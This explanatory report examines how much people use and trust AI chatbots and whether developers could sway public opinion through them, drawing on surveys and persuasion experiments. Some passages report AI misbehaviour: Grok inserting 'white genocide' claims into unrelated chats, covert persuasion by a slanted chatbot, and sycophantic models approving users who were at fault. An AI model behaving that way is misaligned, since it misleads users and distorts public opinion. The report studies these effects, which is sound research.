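# Public trust in AI chatbots as sources of information, and their developers' influence on public opinion

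## What would let a chatbot's developer sway public opinion?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in conversation using a large language model, a statistical model of text that produces replies word by word. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. People use them to do homework, write letters and computer code, and find information, such as whether a symptom matters or what a ballot measure would do. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems, which include chatbots, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published.

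A few companies train the models behind the most popular chatbots. Here, "developer" means such a company, including the staff who train the model and the owners who direct them. Each developer decides how its chatbot answers everyone who asks, and many people fear that a developer could use this control to steer what millions believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, illustrate the fear with Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. A developer might also shift opinion unintentionally if training biases the chatbot's answers.

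The economics paper *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to lead voters to decisions they would not make if its reporting were unbiased. By the same comparison, a chatbot sways a person if it leads her to a decision she would not make if its answers were unbiased. She can learn a great deal from a chatbot, and change her mind as a result, without being swayed in this sense.

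### How an answer comes about

Suppose a resident of a large city asks a chatbot whether the city should adopt rent control, a legal limit on rents. Long before she asked, the developer collected an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and its staff and contractors removed duplicates and filtered out material they did not want. The remaining text probably included economists' papers, newspaper columns and posts from tenants' forums. The model then learned by repeatedly predicting the next word in this text, while training software adjusted the model's internal numbers after each error. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the people who write such text from the developer who selects it. The developer determines how much of the available writing on rent control the model sees.

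At this stage the model can continue a text but has no consistent way of answering questions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and rewards it for replies that human raters or other models score highly. The developer's employees decide what counts as good, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published their rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the result. At Anthropic, one person wrote most of the equivalent document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to discuss the arguments on contested political topics but, by default, to keep its own opinions to itself. Both companies present these texts as targets, which their models sometimes miss.

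Before the model receives the resident's question, it receives the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that she usually cannot see. The developer writes the system prompt for its own app. A bank or a newspaper can build a service on another company's model and add its own instructions, so the name on the screen does not always belong to the company that trained the model. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's hard rules override everyone else's, but users can change many defaults, including tone and point of view, by asking.

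The program may then search the web and add pages that match the question to the model's input. This step, called retrieval, lets the answer draw on last week's council debate. Site owners control the content of those pages, but the developer decides when the program searches and which search service it uses. Many chatbots also keep a memory of earlier conversations. If the resident once mentioned that she rents, or that she owns two flats, the answer may reflect it. The developer decides what the program stores and how it uses that information. OpenAI treats memory as a product feature outside the Model Spec, so people who read the published rules learn only part of what shapes an answer.

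According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how companies build and test most of the advanced models, partly because the companies guard trade secrets.

### Trust, reliance and primary sources

Trust is a person's belief that a chatbot's answers are correct or fair. Reliance is accepting those answers or acting on them, whether or not the person says they trust chatbots. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers on advice from AI systems and argue that researchers should measure the two separately. People may have to use a system they don't much trust, or may trust one mainly because it agrees with them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health questions, cites experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI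 system but not how much they trusted it.

Trust in chatbots and reliance on them can differ widely. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI systems make things up, reason shallowly and are weak at mathematics. They still relied on AI more than on human experts, whom they trusted more, apparently because approaching an expert is socially harder than typing a question. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but these do show that a survey finding of low trust is not enough to determine how much influence chatbots have. Records of conversations are also incomplete evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they contain what users type next but mostly omit users' beliefs and later decisions.

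Reliance need not be a mistake. People depend on doctors and encyclopedias they cannot check. Askell and Carlsmith consider the same dependence on an AI healthy if it is reliable and people's trust in it depends on how reliable it is. A developer who quietly introduced a slant would be exploiting people's slowness to adjust their trust.

How much a source can sway someone also depends on where else she looks. A primary source is the first or only place she asks. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) gives an example in which ten people read outlet A, but each splits their attention equally between A and nine other outlets. Two people read only outlet B. Weighted by attention, A has the equivalent of one reader and B has two.

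Andrea Prat, the economist behind this way of counting, used it to calculate an upper limit on a source's influence in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (2020), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A source's attention share, A, is the fraction of a voter's news time that she gives to it, averaged over all voters. If a fraction m of voters are naive, meaning that each follows one of her sources at random, and the rest are immune to manipulation, the source can swing at most m × A of the vote.

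Prat applies this to an imaginary country of 20 million people where two television channels have 10 million viewers each. The first channel's viewers watch nothing else, but the second channel's viewers all use other sources too. The first has an attention share of 50% and the second 18.75%. If one voter in ten were naive, the ceilings would be 5% of the vote for the first channel and just under 2% for the second.

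This model is crude, as Prat acknowledges. It treats an hour with any source as equally informative, and it fits chatbots awkwardly, since an hour with a chatbot that retrieves newspaper articles is partly an hour with the newspapers. But it does explain why the number of users alone is a poor measure of a developer's influence. A chatbot can mislead the resident much less if she consults it after attending a council meeting and reading two local papers than if she consults it instead of doing so.

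### Five conditions

A developer can sway public opinion only if five things hold together:

1. Many people ask its chatbot about the matter.
2. They believe the answers.
3. The answers lean to one side.
4. The lean changes what people think.
5. The changes add up across the population, because few developers serve most users and other sources do not cancel the effect.

Suppose a city with a million voters will soon hold a referendum on rent control, and the developer of the city's most popular chatbot wants the measure to fail. All the numbers for this city are invented.

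Perhaps 400,000 voters use the chatbot, but mostly for recipes, spreadsheets and job applications. If one in twenty asks about rent control, 20,000 people see an answer on it. Rates this low are realistic. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The share of people who ask is presumably higher, since someone who has a hundred conversations needs to raise the subject in only one of them to be counted. The chatbot could bring up rent control unprompted, though users might well notice.

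Some of the 20,000 will not believe what they read. They may discount it as a company's opinion, check it elsewhere, or only want material for a school debate. If half accept the answer, that leaves 10,000.

A developer's influence also depends on whether its chatbot's answers are slanted, meaning that they systematically lean one way. A chatbot that praises rent control to one user and condemns it to the next has no slant on average, and one that flatters its users may do just that, giving tenants the case for rent control and landlords the case against. It is also hard to say what an answer without slant would contain. If the research on rent control mostly points one way, an accurate summary will favour one side, and campaigners on the other side will call it biased. Prat's definition of power relies on some standard of unbiased reporting, but people disagree about that standard on many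 political questions.

Suppose the answers do lean against the measure. A tenant whose rent is about to rise by a third may read that rent control discourages building, believe it, and still vote for the measure. Other people already knew the argument, or are convinced by it but forget it before polling day. If one in ten of the 10,000 believers switches from yes to no, the developer has moved 1,000 voters, or 0.1% of the electorate.

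Even these shifts may not show up in overall public opinion, because other influences can offset them. A rival's chatbot may lean the other way, the tenants' union may campaign door to door, and the local paper may publish an investigation of landlords. Offsetting is less likely if one developer serves nearly everybody, or if several chatbots lean the same way, which can happen without any agreement between their developers.

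These conditions multiply, so one small factor keeps the total effect small, but a change in users' habits could increase it quickly. If all 400,000 users asked about the referendum, and believed the answers and switched sides at the same rates, 20,000 votes would move, enough to decide a close contest. The factors also affect one another. A developer who wants more effect can make the chatbot argue harder or raise the subject more often, but Velez and colleagues point out that either change makes the effort easier to detect. Users who detect it may stop believing the answers, or stop asking.

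### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers test whether chatbots change opinions by running experiments with random assignment. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not would reveal little, because the two groups probably differed in age, schooling and politics to begin with. For example, researchers might recruit 2,000 residents and randomly assign 1,000 to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue against rent control and the other 1,000, the control group, to talk with it about gardening. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to record. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the conversation.

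If 50% of the control group supports rent control afterwards, compared with 45% of the group that heard the arguments, the persuasive effect is 5 percentage points. A different sample of 2,000 residents would have given a slightly different figure, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Here it runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. With only 100 people in each group, the same 5-point difference would have an interval from roughly −9 to 19 points, and the experiment could not show whether the arguments raised or lowered support.

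Many studies measure opinion on a five-point scale, from strong opposition to strong support, and report the effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 1.25 scale points and the conversation lowers average support by 0.2 points, the effect is 0.2 / 1.25 = 0.16 standard deviations. This unit lets readers compare studies that used different scales.

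No fixed rate converts points on an opinion scale into percentage points of support. In one part of their experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue openly against participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and support for one specific proposal by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 24.9). Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found a shift of 0.363 scale points on immigration policy, which corresponded to about 13 percentage points on one of their questions. Both teams counted neutral answers as not supporting the proposal, so a move from neutral to mild support raises the percentage, but a move from strong to mild opposition doesn't.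 The change in percentage points therefore depends heavily on how many people started near the line between neutral and support.

The timing and method of measurement also affect what a result means. An effect measured a minute after the conversation may fade, so careful researchers ask participants again later, as Chen and colleagues did after five weeks. Some evaluations have asked raters how persuasive a text seems, which is easier than measuring changes of opinion. Chen and colleagues object that perceived persuasiveness rarely matches actual persuasiveness, and they fault OpenAI for basing a risk rating largely on raters' perceptions.

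Their more basic objection concerns exposure. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide persuasion into two steps, since a person must receive a message before she can accept it. A typical experiment guarantees the first step by paying people to have the conversation and telling the chatbot which side to argue. It measures how many of them then accept the argument, but not how many would have asked without being paid. In the invented city, a 5-point effect among the 20,000 voters who ask about rent control comes to 1,000 votes in a million, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point, which is far too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

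## How many people get news, facts and advice from chatbots?

About half of American adults now use chatbots, and surveys in several other countries have found similar levels of use. Most users look things up with them, but far fewer use them to follow the news, and very few ask them how to vote. The first condition for a developer's influence is that many people ask its chatbot about a topic, and whether this holds depends heavily on the topic.

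### Who uses chatbots, and which ones

*American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 whether they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49% said yes, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. In August 2024, 33% said they had *ever used* one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to the old question but no to the new one, so the true rise is probably more than 16 percentage points.

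Many users are occasional. About 24% of adults use a chatbot every day, 10% several times a week and 15% less often.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also found that younger adults are much more likely than older ones to use chatbots. Among adults under 30, 66% use them, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those 65 and older. Richer people use them more than poorer people (66% against 41%). Men and women are about equally likely to use them, though more men do so daily. Use barely differs by party (49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats), so a developer can reach both sides. But older Americans vote at higher rates than younger ones, so chatbots reach a smaller share of voters than of all adults.

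Pew Research Center also asked about seven chatbots by name:

| Chatbot | Company | US adults who ever use it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 44% |
| Gemini | Google | 24% |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 17% |
| Meta AI | Meta | 14% |
| Grok | xAI | 8% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 6% |
| Character.ai | Character.AI | 3% |

Roughly nine in ten chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT. The share of all adults who use it was 18% in mid-2023 and 34% in early 2025, though the wording of that question also changed. The percentages in the table add up to 116, or more than two chatbots per user. Someone who uses two chatbots could notice an odd answer from one of them about rent control, but only if she asks both the same question, and Pew did not ask how often people do that.

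### Facts, advice and health

In Pew's February survey, 86% of chatbot users, or 42% of all adults, search for information with chatbots. Far fewer adults use them for fun (25%), medical advice (20%), diet and fitness information (20%), news (13%), emotional support (10%) or companionship (4%). The other big use is job tasks, for which 38% of employed adults use chatbots.

The best evidence on how fast the use of chatbots for information has grown comes from a yearly study by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford. Its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten's online summary, *Generative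 AI and News Report 2026* (2026). The trends come from the six countries that have been in the study since 2024.

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. When asked for more detail, 24% said they had researched a topic, 20% had sought advice and 18% had asked factual questions. Weekly use for any purpose rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), and then to 51% in 2026. Daily use reached 28%, according to fg-zettelkasten.

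The two organisations' figures for the United States are hard to reconcile, because Simon puts weekly use at 49%, as high as Pew's figure for people who *ever* use a chatbot. Six months of growth between the surveys explains part of the discrepancy. The samples probably explain some of the rest, since Pew recruits its panel at random and interviews some people by telephone, while YouGov fills quotas from people who answer surveys online. Those people are likely to be more comfortable with new software than the average adult.

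On health, too, the wording affects the result. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI tools or chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). Pew's figure for "medical advice" is lower, at 20%, even though Pew asked about any use and KFF asked about use at least monthly. Someone who asks a chatbot what a blood test measures has looked up health information but might not call it medical advice. Some of KFF's respondents may also have counted the AI summaries in their search results as "AI tools".

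Whichever figure is more accurate, at least a fifth of American adults have asked a chatbot about their health. Wrong answers to such questions can do harm, and people once took many of these questions to a doctor, a pharmacist or a search engine.

### News

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. In the largest survey on the subject, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories answered questions online in January and February 2026. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. In the same survey, 54% got news from social media and video platforms and 52% from television, according to Tobitt's article *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026).

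Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Use doubled in some countries, reaching 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece, but stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in the United Kingdom. Tobitt quotes the researchers' explanation that people take up chatbots for news more readily where they already get it through search engines, social media and news aggregators than where they still go straight to a newspaper's site.

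Young people are the most likely to use chatbots for news. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 17% do so each week, compared with 5% of the oldest group. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the people who follow the news most intensively use chatbots for it each week, compared with 7% of those who look at the news once a day. Weekly use is also above average among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), perhaps because they take more interest in news. By Prat's method of counting attention, developers' influence on these people is limited because they also use many other sources.

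People who use chatbots for news often start from a story they found elsewhere. The most common use overall is asking a follow-up question about a story (42% of these users), followed by getting the latest news (35%), summarising a story (34%) and evaluating a source (33%). In South Korea and Taiwan, where many people are used to news aggregators, users most often ask for the latest news, while in the United Kingdom and Canada they most often ask for summaries.

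When people ask a chatbot follow-up questions about the news, its developer has a chance to influence their opinions that a headline service doesn't have. For example, a resident who reads in a newspaper that the council will vote on rent control might then ask a chatbot whether rent control works, and so get an assessment of the policy from the chatbot.

Most people who use chatbots for news don't claim to check the sources regularly. Tobitt reports that about 42% say they always or often click through to the original articles, with national figures ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Reuters Institute also gives a figure of 4%, but this is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. The equivalent shares are 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. All these figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible.

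American surveys differ widely on how many people get news from chatbots, mainly because their questions differ. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a second Pew survey, from August 2026, which asked people how often they get news this way.

| Source | Place and time | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | 48 markets, January–February 2026 | Used a chatbot for news in the past week | 10% |
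| Tobitt | United States, January–February 2026 | The same | 6% |
| Simon | Six countries, August–September 2026 | Use AI for news (weekly) | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | United States, February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot to get news | 13% |
| Haner | United States, August 2026 | Get news from chatbots often or sometimes | 15% |
| Haner | United States, August 2026 | Get news from chatbots at least rarely | 35% |
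| Haner | United States, August 2026 | Prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news | 1% |

The 13% and 35% figures come from the same organisation, six months apart, and both seem to measure whether people ever get news from a chatbot. The gap is probably due to the form of the question. In February, respondents answered yes or no to each use on a list, and someone who had asked about a headline once or twice may well have said no. In August, that person could choose "rarely". Growth cannot explain the gap, because 25% had already chosen "rarely" or more in 2025.

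The August question is the best of these for tracking change because Pew asked it in both years. The share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15%, and the share who never do fell from 75% to 65%. These results seem to conflict with the Reuters Institute's finding of no growth in the United States, but the Institute's survey took place at least six months earlier and asked only about the past week.

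None of these survey questions measures exactly how many people ask chatbots about contested public issues, which is the number that matters for a developer's influence. It must lie between the number who get "news" from chatbots and the number who get "information" from them. A question about news can miss a voter who asks a chatbot whether rent control reduces building, because the voter may think of that as research. A question about information also counts people who only look up things like train times or the boiling point of sugar.

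### AI answers in search results

People who have never opened a chatbot may still read answers from a language model every day, because Google and other search engines now place AI-written summaries above their links. In the countries that Simon and his colleagues surveyed, 57% of people had seen or engaged with such an answer in the previous week. In the United States, 60% told Pew that they read the summaries, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure. The unsure answers are a reason to treat all these figures with caution, because people can't accurately report reading AI-written text if they don't recognise it.

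Surveys of chatbot use mostly leave out these summaries. ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot, used by 44% of American adults, but more adults than that read search summaries. Google runs the most popular search engine, so its models may reach more Americans than OpenAI's do. A summary of a few sentences probably gives a developer less room to persuade than a conversation does, but it also reaches people who never decided to consult an AI system.

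The Reuters Institute notes that Google disables its AI summaries for some searches about breaking news and shows a row of publishers' stories instead, but background questions related to the news can still bring up a summary. A search for last night's council vote might lead to the local paper, while a search for the effects of rent control might bring up an AI summary.

### What usage logs add

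Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Developers have records of actual conversations, and Anthropic has published several analyses of how Americans use Claude for politics.

Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a category that includes following the news, academic research and dealing with government services. This includes the 0.51% about elections or voting that Velez and colleagues cite. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%. That would be only about 25 requests even if all 250,000 conversations were American, so the figure is imprecise, but such requests were clearly rare at that point in the campaign.

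*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the research newsletter Free Systems, used a different set of Anthropic data, from April and May 2026. It put politics at about half a percent of US conversations, which ranked it 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. That share is less than a tenth of Anthropic's 5.75%, probably mainly because the two classified conversations differently. Free Systems counted conversations that were *primarily* about politics and public records, while Anthropic counted any that touched on a much wider range of subjects. A student's essay on housing policy could fall into Anthropic's category but be classed as homework in Free Systems' count.

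Nearly half of the political conversations in the Free Systems data ended in an explanation, and more than a fifth in an analysis or summary. Only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

People ask chatbots about politics more as an election approaches. Free Systems compared eight states that held congressional primaries in May with 22 that held theirs later. Between April and May, the share of conversations about politics rose in the states with May primaries and barely changed in the others, which suggests that the primaries raised it by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Because eight states is a small sample, the researchers checked whether other topics had risen as much. Only two of 210 topics rose more than politics in the states with May primaries, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

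The general election had a far larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The latter share was about ten times that in the autumn sample. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* quotes Anthropic as saying that election-related activity was under 0.5% of use for most of 2024 and just over 1% near the vote. Those figures include businesses' use of its models, so they probably understate how often individuals asked about elections.

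The number of people behind the 0.51% depends on how much each person uses Claude. A user who has 20 conversations a week would have 160 over an eight-week campaign, of which an average of 0.8 would be about the election. If election conversations were spread evenly, most users would have about one. In reality some people have many and others have none, and counts of conversations don't show how many people are in each group. The same arithmetic explains how over a quarter of chatbot users can say they get news from chatbots even though news makes up little of what they type.

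Claude's users are also a small and probably unusual group. In February, 6% of American adults used it, and Free Systems found that the most common requests were about business operations, homework, promotional writing and starting a business. ChatGPT has about seven times as many American users, who may ask about politics more or less often than Claude's users do.

### Where people ask a chatbot first

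When the Reuters Institute asked about motives, 24% of people who use chatbots for news, or between 2% and 3% of all respondents, said that chatbots are the first place they go for most things. No survey here asked directly whether a chatbot was the first or only place people took a particular question, and this one came closest. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use search engines and news sites less, with the larger drop for search engines.

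The figures suggest that chatbots have become a primary source for many people's everyday factual questions, background on a topic and some kinds of personal advice, including health advice. For these purposes, they replace web searches more often than they replace newspapers. For current events, people use chatbots as a supplement. Almost nobody relies mainly on them for news, and the people who use them most for news have plenty of other sources.

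Prat's formula suggests that chatbots could have little influence on votes through news alone. If the 1% of people whose main news source is AI spend all their news time on it, and the other 9% who use it weekly spend a tenth of theirs, the attention share of all chatbots together is 1% + 0.9% = 1.9%. If one voter in ten is naive, chatbots could swing at most 0.19% of the vote, even if every developer pushed in the same direction. By comparison, the television channel in Prat's imaginary country whose viewers watched nothing else could swing up to 5%.

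That calculation covers general news, but a voter may use far fewer sources for a particular decision. Anthropic found that most people who asked Claude about the midterms asked for facts, such as how to register or where candidates stood. When they asked about judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. Newspapers and television may barely cover the race for a county judge, and voters often know neither candidate. A developer is unlikely to be a voter's main source on a presidential race, but its chatbot may be the only source she consults on contests lower on the ballot.

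## Why do people believe what chatbots tell them?

Surveys of trust in chatbots seem to contradict one another. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report found that only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust is higher among people who use chatbots (44%) than among those who don't (17%). In the nine-country survey by Simon and his colleagues, 75% of people who use AI for factual questions trust the answers, as do 76% of those who use it for advice and 72% of those who use it for news. Yet only 21% say they use AI because its information is more reliable than what they get elsewhere. More say they use it because it is faster and easier (64%) or because they can converse with it (56%).

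Part of the conflict comes from the wording. The 21% think AI is *more* reliable than other sources, but someone who trusts both equally may still use AI because it is quicker. The 80% who don't say they trust chatbot news include people with no opinion, and Simon notes that many people have no clear view on whether AI output is trustworthy. The gap between 44% and 72% is harder to explain. The surveys covered different countries, and people may judge the answers they have received more favourably than chatbot news in general.

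### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

Users may trust chatbots more than non-users do because people who already trust them choose to use them, or because using a chatbot builds trust. If use builds trust, a developer's potential influence grows faster than its audience, because new users also become more likely to believe the answers.

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or use leads people to trust them. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot use tends to be higher in countries where more people trust chatbot news. The relationship is weaker for social media, probably because people come across news there by accident but have to decide to ask a chatbot. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) also found a link between trust and use among 934 individuals, but it too measured both at the same time.

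By the Reuters Institute's figures, more than three-quarters of the people who trust chatbot news don't use it, and more than half of its users don't say they trust it. Of every 1,000 people, about 100 use chatbots for news. About 44 of them trust chatbot news, as do about 153 of the other 900. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found no direct link between students' trust in chatbots and their intention to use them. But students who trusted chatbots more also found them more useful and easier to use, and students with those opinions were more likely to intend to use them. This fits the finding that convenience is the main attraction.

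Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Participants' ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 scale points a day, or just over half a point between the first day and the last. They also became slightly more willing to follow its advice. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a 14-day trial of an emotional support chatbot in which average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Neither result proves that use builds trust, because neither study had a comparison group that didn't use a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues also analysed only people who stayed to the end, and those who disliked the chatbot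 may have been more likely to leave.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, and could change their answer after each conversation. Participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the start. Their reliance did not grow as the chatbot proved helpful, and it fell only when they saw evidence that the chatbot was wrong.

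People therefore seem to start out with a good deal of trust in chatbots. Further use may raise their opinion of a chatbot a little, while noticing mistakes lowers it. The initial trust may come from earlier use, since the participants in the first of these experiments were psychology students, who had probably used chatbots before.

### Fluent and confident wording

People who are unsure of an answer often hesitate, and listeners take this as a sign of doubt, but a chatbot can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) sums up research in which coherent writing and a confident tone led people to overestimate how reliable answers were. References also raised trust, even when they were irrelevant or the chatbot had made them up. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, access to sources may help people spot a wrong answer,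 but citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim.

Jones and colleagues' first experiment, with 123 students, suggests that the truth of a chatbot's answer may have little effect on whether people believe it. For some students, the chatbot argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it moved these students' confidence towards its side by 45 points on average, and by 46 points among the 24 for whom it argued for a false answer. That group is small, but across all four experiments the researchers found an advantage for true answers only when participants had started out very confident.

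The conversation itself also adds to the effect. In the third experiment, some participants saw only the chatbot's recommended answer, which persuaded them much less than a discussion did. However, participants had some reason to defer to the chatbot, because the researchers chose questions that people find hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, no better than chance.

Admitting doubt can lower people's trust in an AI system, but the effect depends on how the doubt is expressed. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted an AI search engine less, and agreed with it less often, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Marking it on individual parts of the text made people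 agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. Showing it for the answer as a whole made them less confident in their own final decisions.

### The belief that a machine has no motive

People know that a landlord has an interest in how he answers a question about rent control, but many assume that a computer program has no such interest. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes studies in which people thought that bad intentions and self-interest influenced algorithms' decisions less than human decisions. It also describes people regarding medical AI systems as impartial even when the systems reproduced biases in their training data. This belief overlooks the motives that a program's developer may have.

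*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested how much apparent neutrality matters by warning some people that a chatbot was politically biased before it challenged their misconceptions. Those given the stronger warning rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). Their willingness to repeat the exercise fell by 0.20 standard deviations, and their general trust in chatbots by only 0.10. People apparently held the bias against this chatbot more than against chatbots in general. If that is typical, a scandal at one developer may do limited damage to trust in its rivals.

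Two experiments compared AI advice with human advice. In one, Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants accepted a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time. The human advisers were ordinary participants, some of whom reasoned badly, so the gap may come as much from the quality of the arguments as from any belief about the advisers' motives.

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could turn people against expert advice. They told 407 people about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers, and gave them experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then talked to an assistant that presented counterarguments. The arguments were deliberately matters of opinion, so neither side was right. Most of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The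 experiment shows that people will abandon expert advice after talking to a chatbot, though participants heard the chatbot's arguments last. No group heard the same arguments from a person, so it is unclear whether a person would have been as persuasive.

### Human-like manner

There is only weak evidence that friendliness makes people trust chatbots. In an experiment reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), about 2,400 people in several countries used randomly assigned versions of a chatbot that were more or less human-like. People rated the most human-like version 0.39 scale points more human-like than the least. The human-like design did not change their opinion of the abilities that matter for factual accuracy, and its effects on trust differed between countries. In Egypt, India and Japan, it did not make the chatbot seem significantly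 more human-like.

Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment also varied the assistant's manner. A warm version greeted participants, praised their questions and used emojis. Another version explained its points with analogies from the participant's job or hobbies. Each change reduced persuasion when used alone, and the two together were about as persuasive as the plain assistant, so a developer evidently doesn't need charm to be believed. The tailoring was rather clumsy, though, because the assistant mentioned the participant's background outright, and a subtler version might do better.

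### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Newer models may behave differently from those tested in 2025.

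To measure the effect on trust, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as justified, and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated its competence and reliability 8% higher and its moral character 9% higher, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other group did, so people may not recognise when they are being flattered.

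These figures compare approval with disapproval, so they don't show whether flattery earns more trust than a balanced answer. A smaller experiment, with 83 people, suggests that it doesn't. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a chatbot that gave both sides, 5.17 for one that agreed with the user and 4.56 for one that disagreed. Only the disagreeing chatbot's score differed from the others by more than chance would explain. This suggests that disagreeing with people lowers their trust more than agreeing with them raises it.

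Developers have a reason to avoid blunt answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people gave a deliberately objective chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect and a highly sycophantic one 4.47. They also rated an ordinary chatbot above the objective one. Since developers train models partly on what users like, such ratings can push the models towards flattery. A chatbot that adopted each user's politics would avoid the lower ratings that come from contradicting users on either side.

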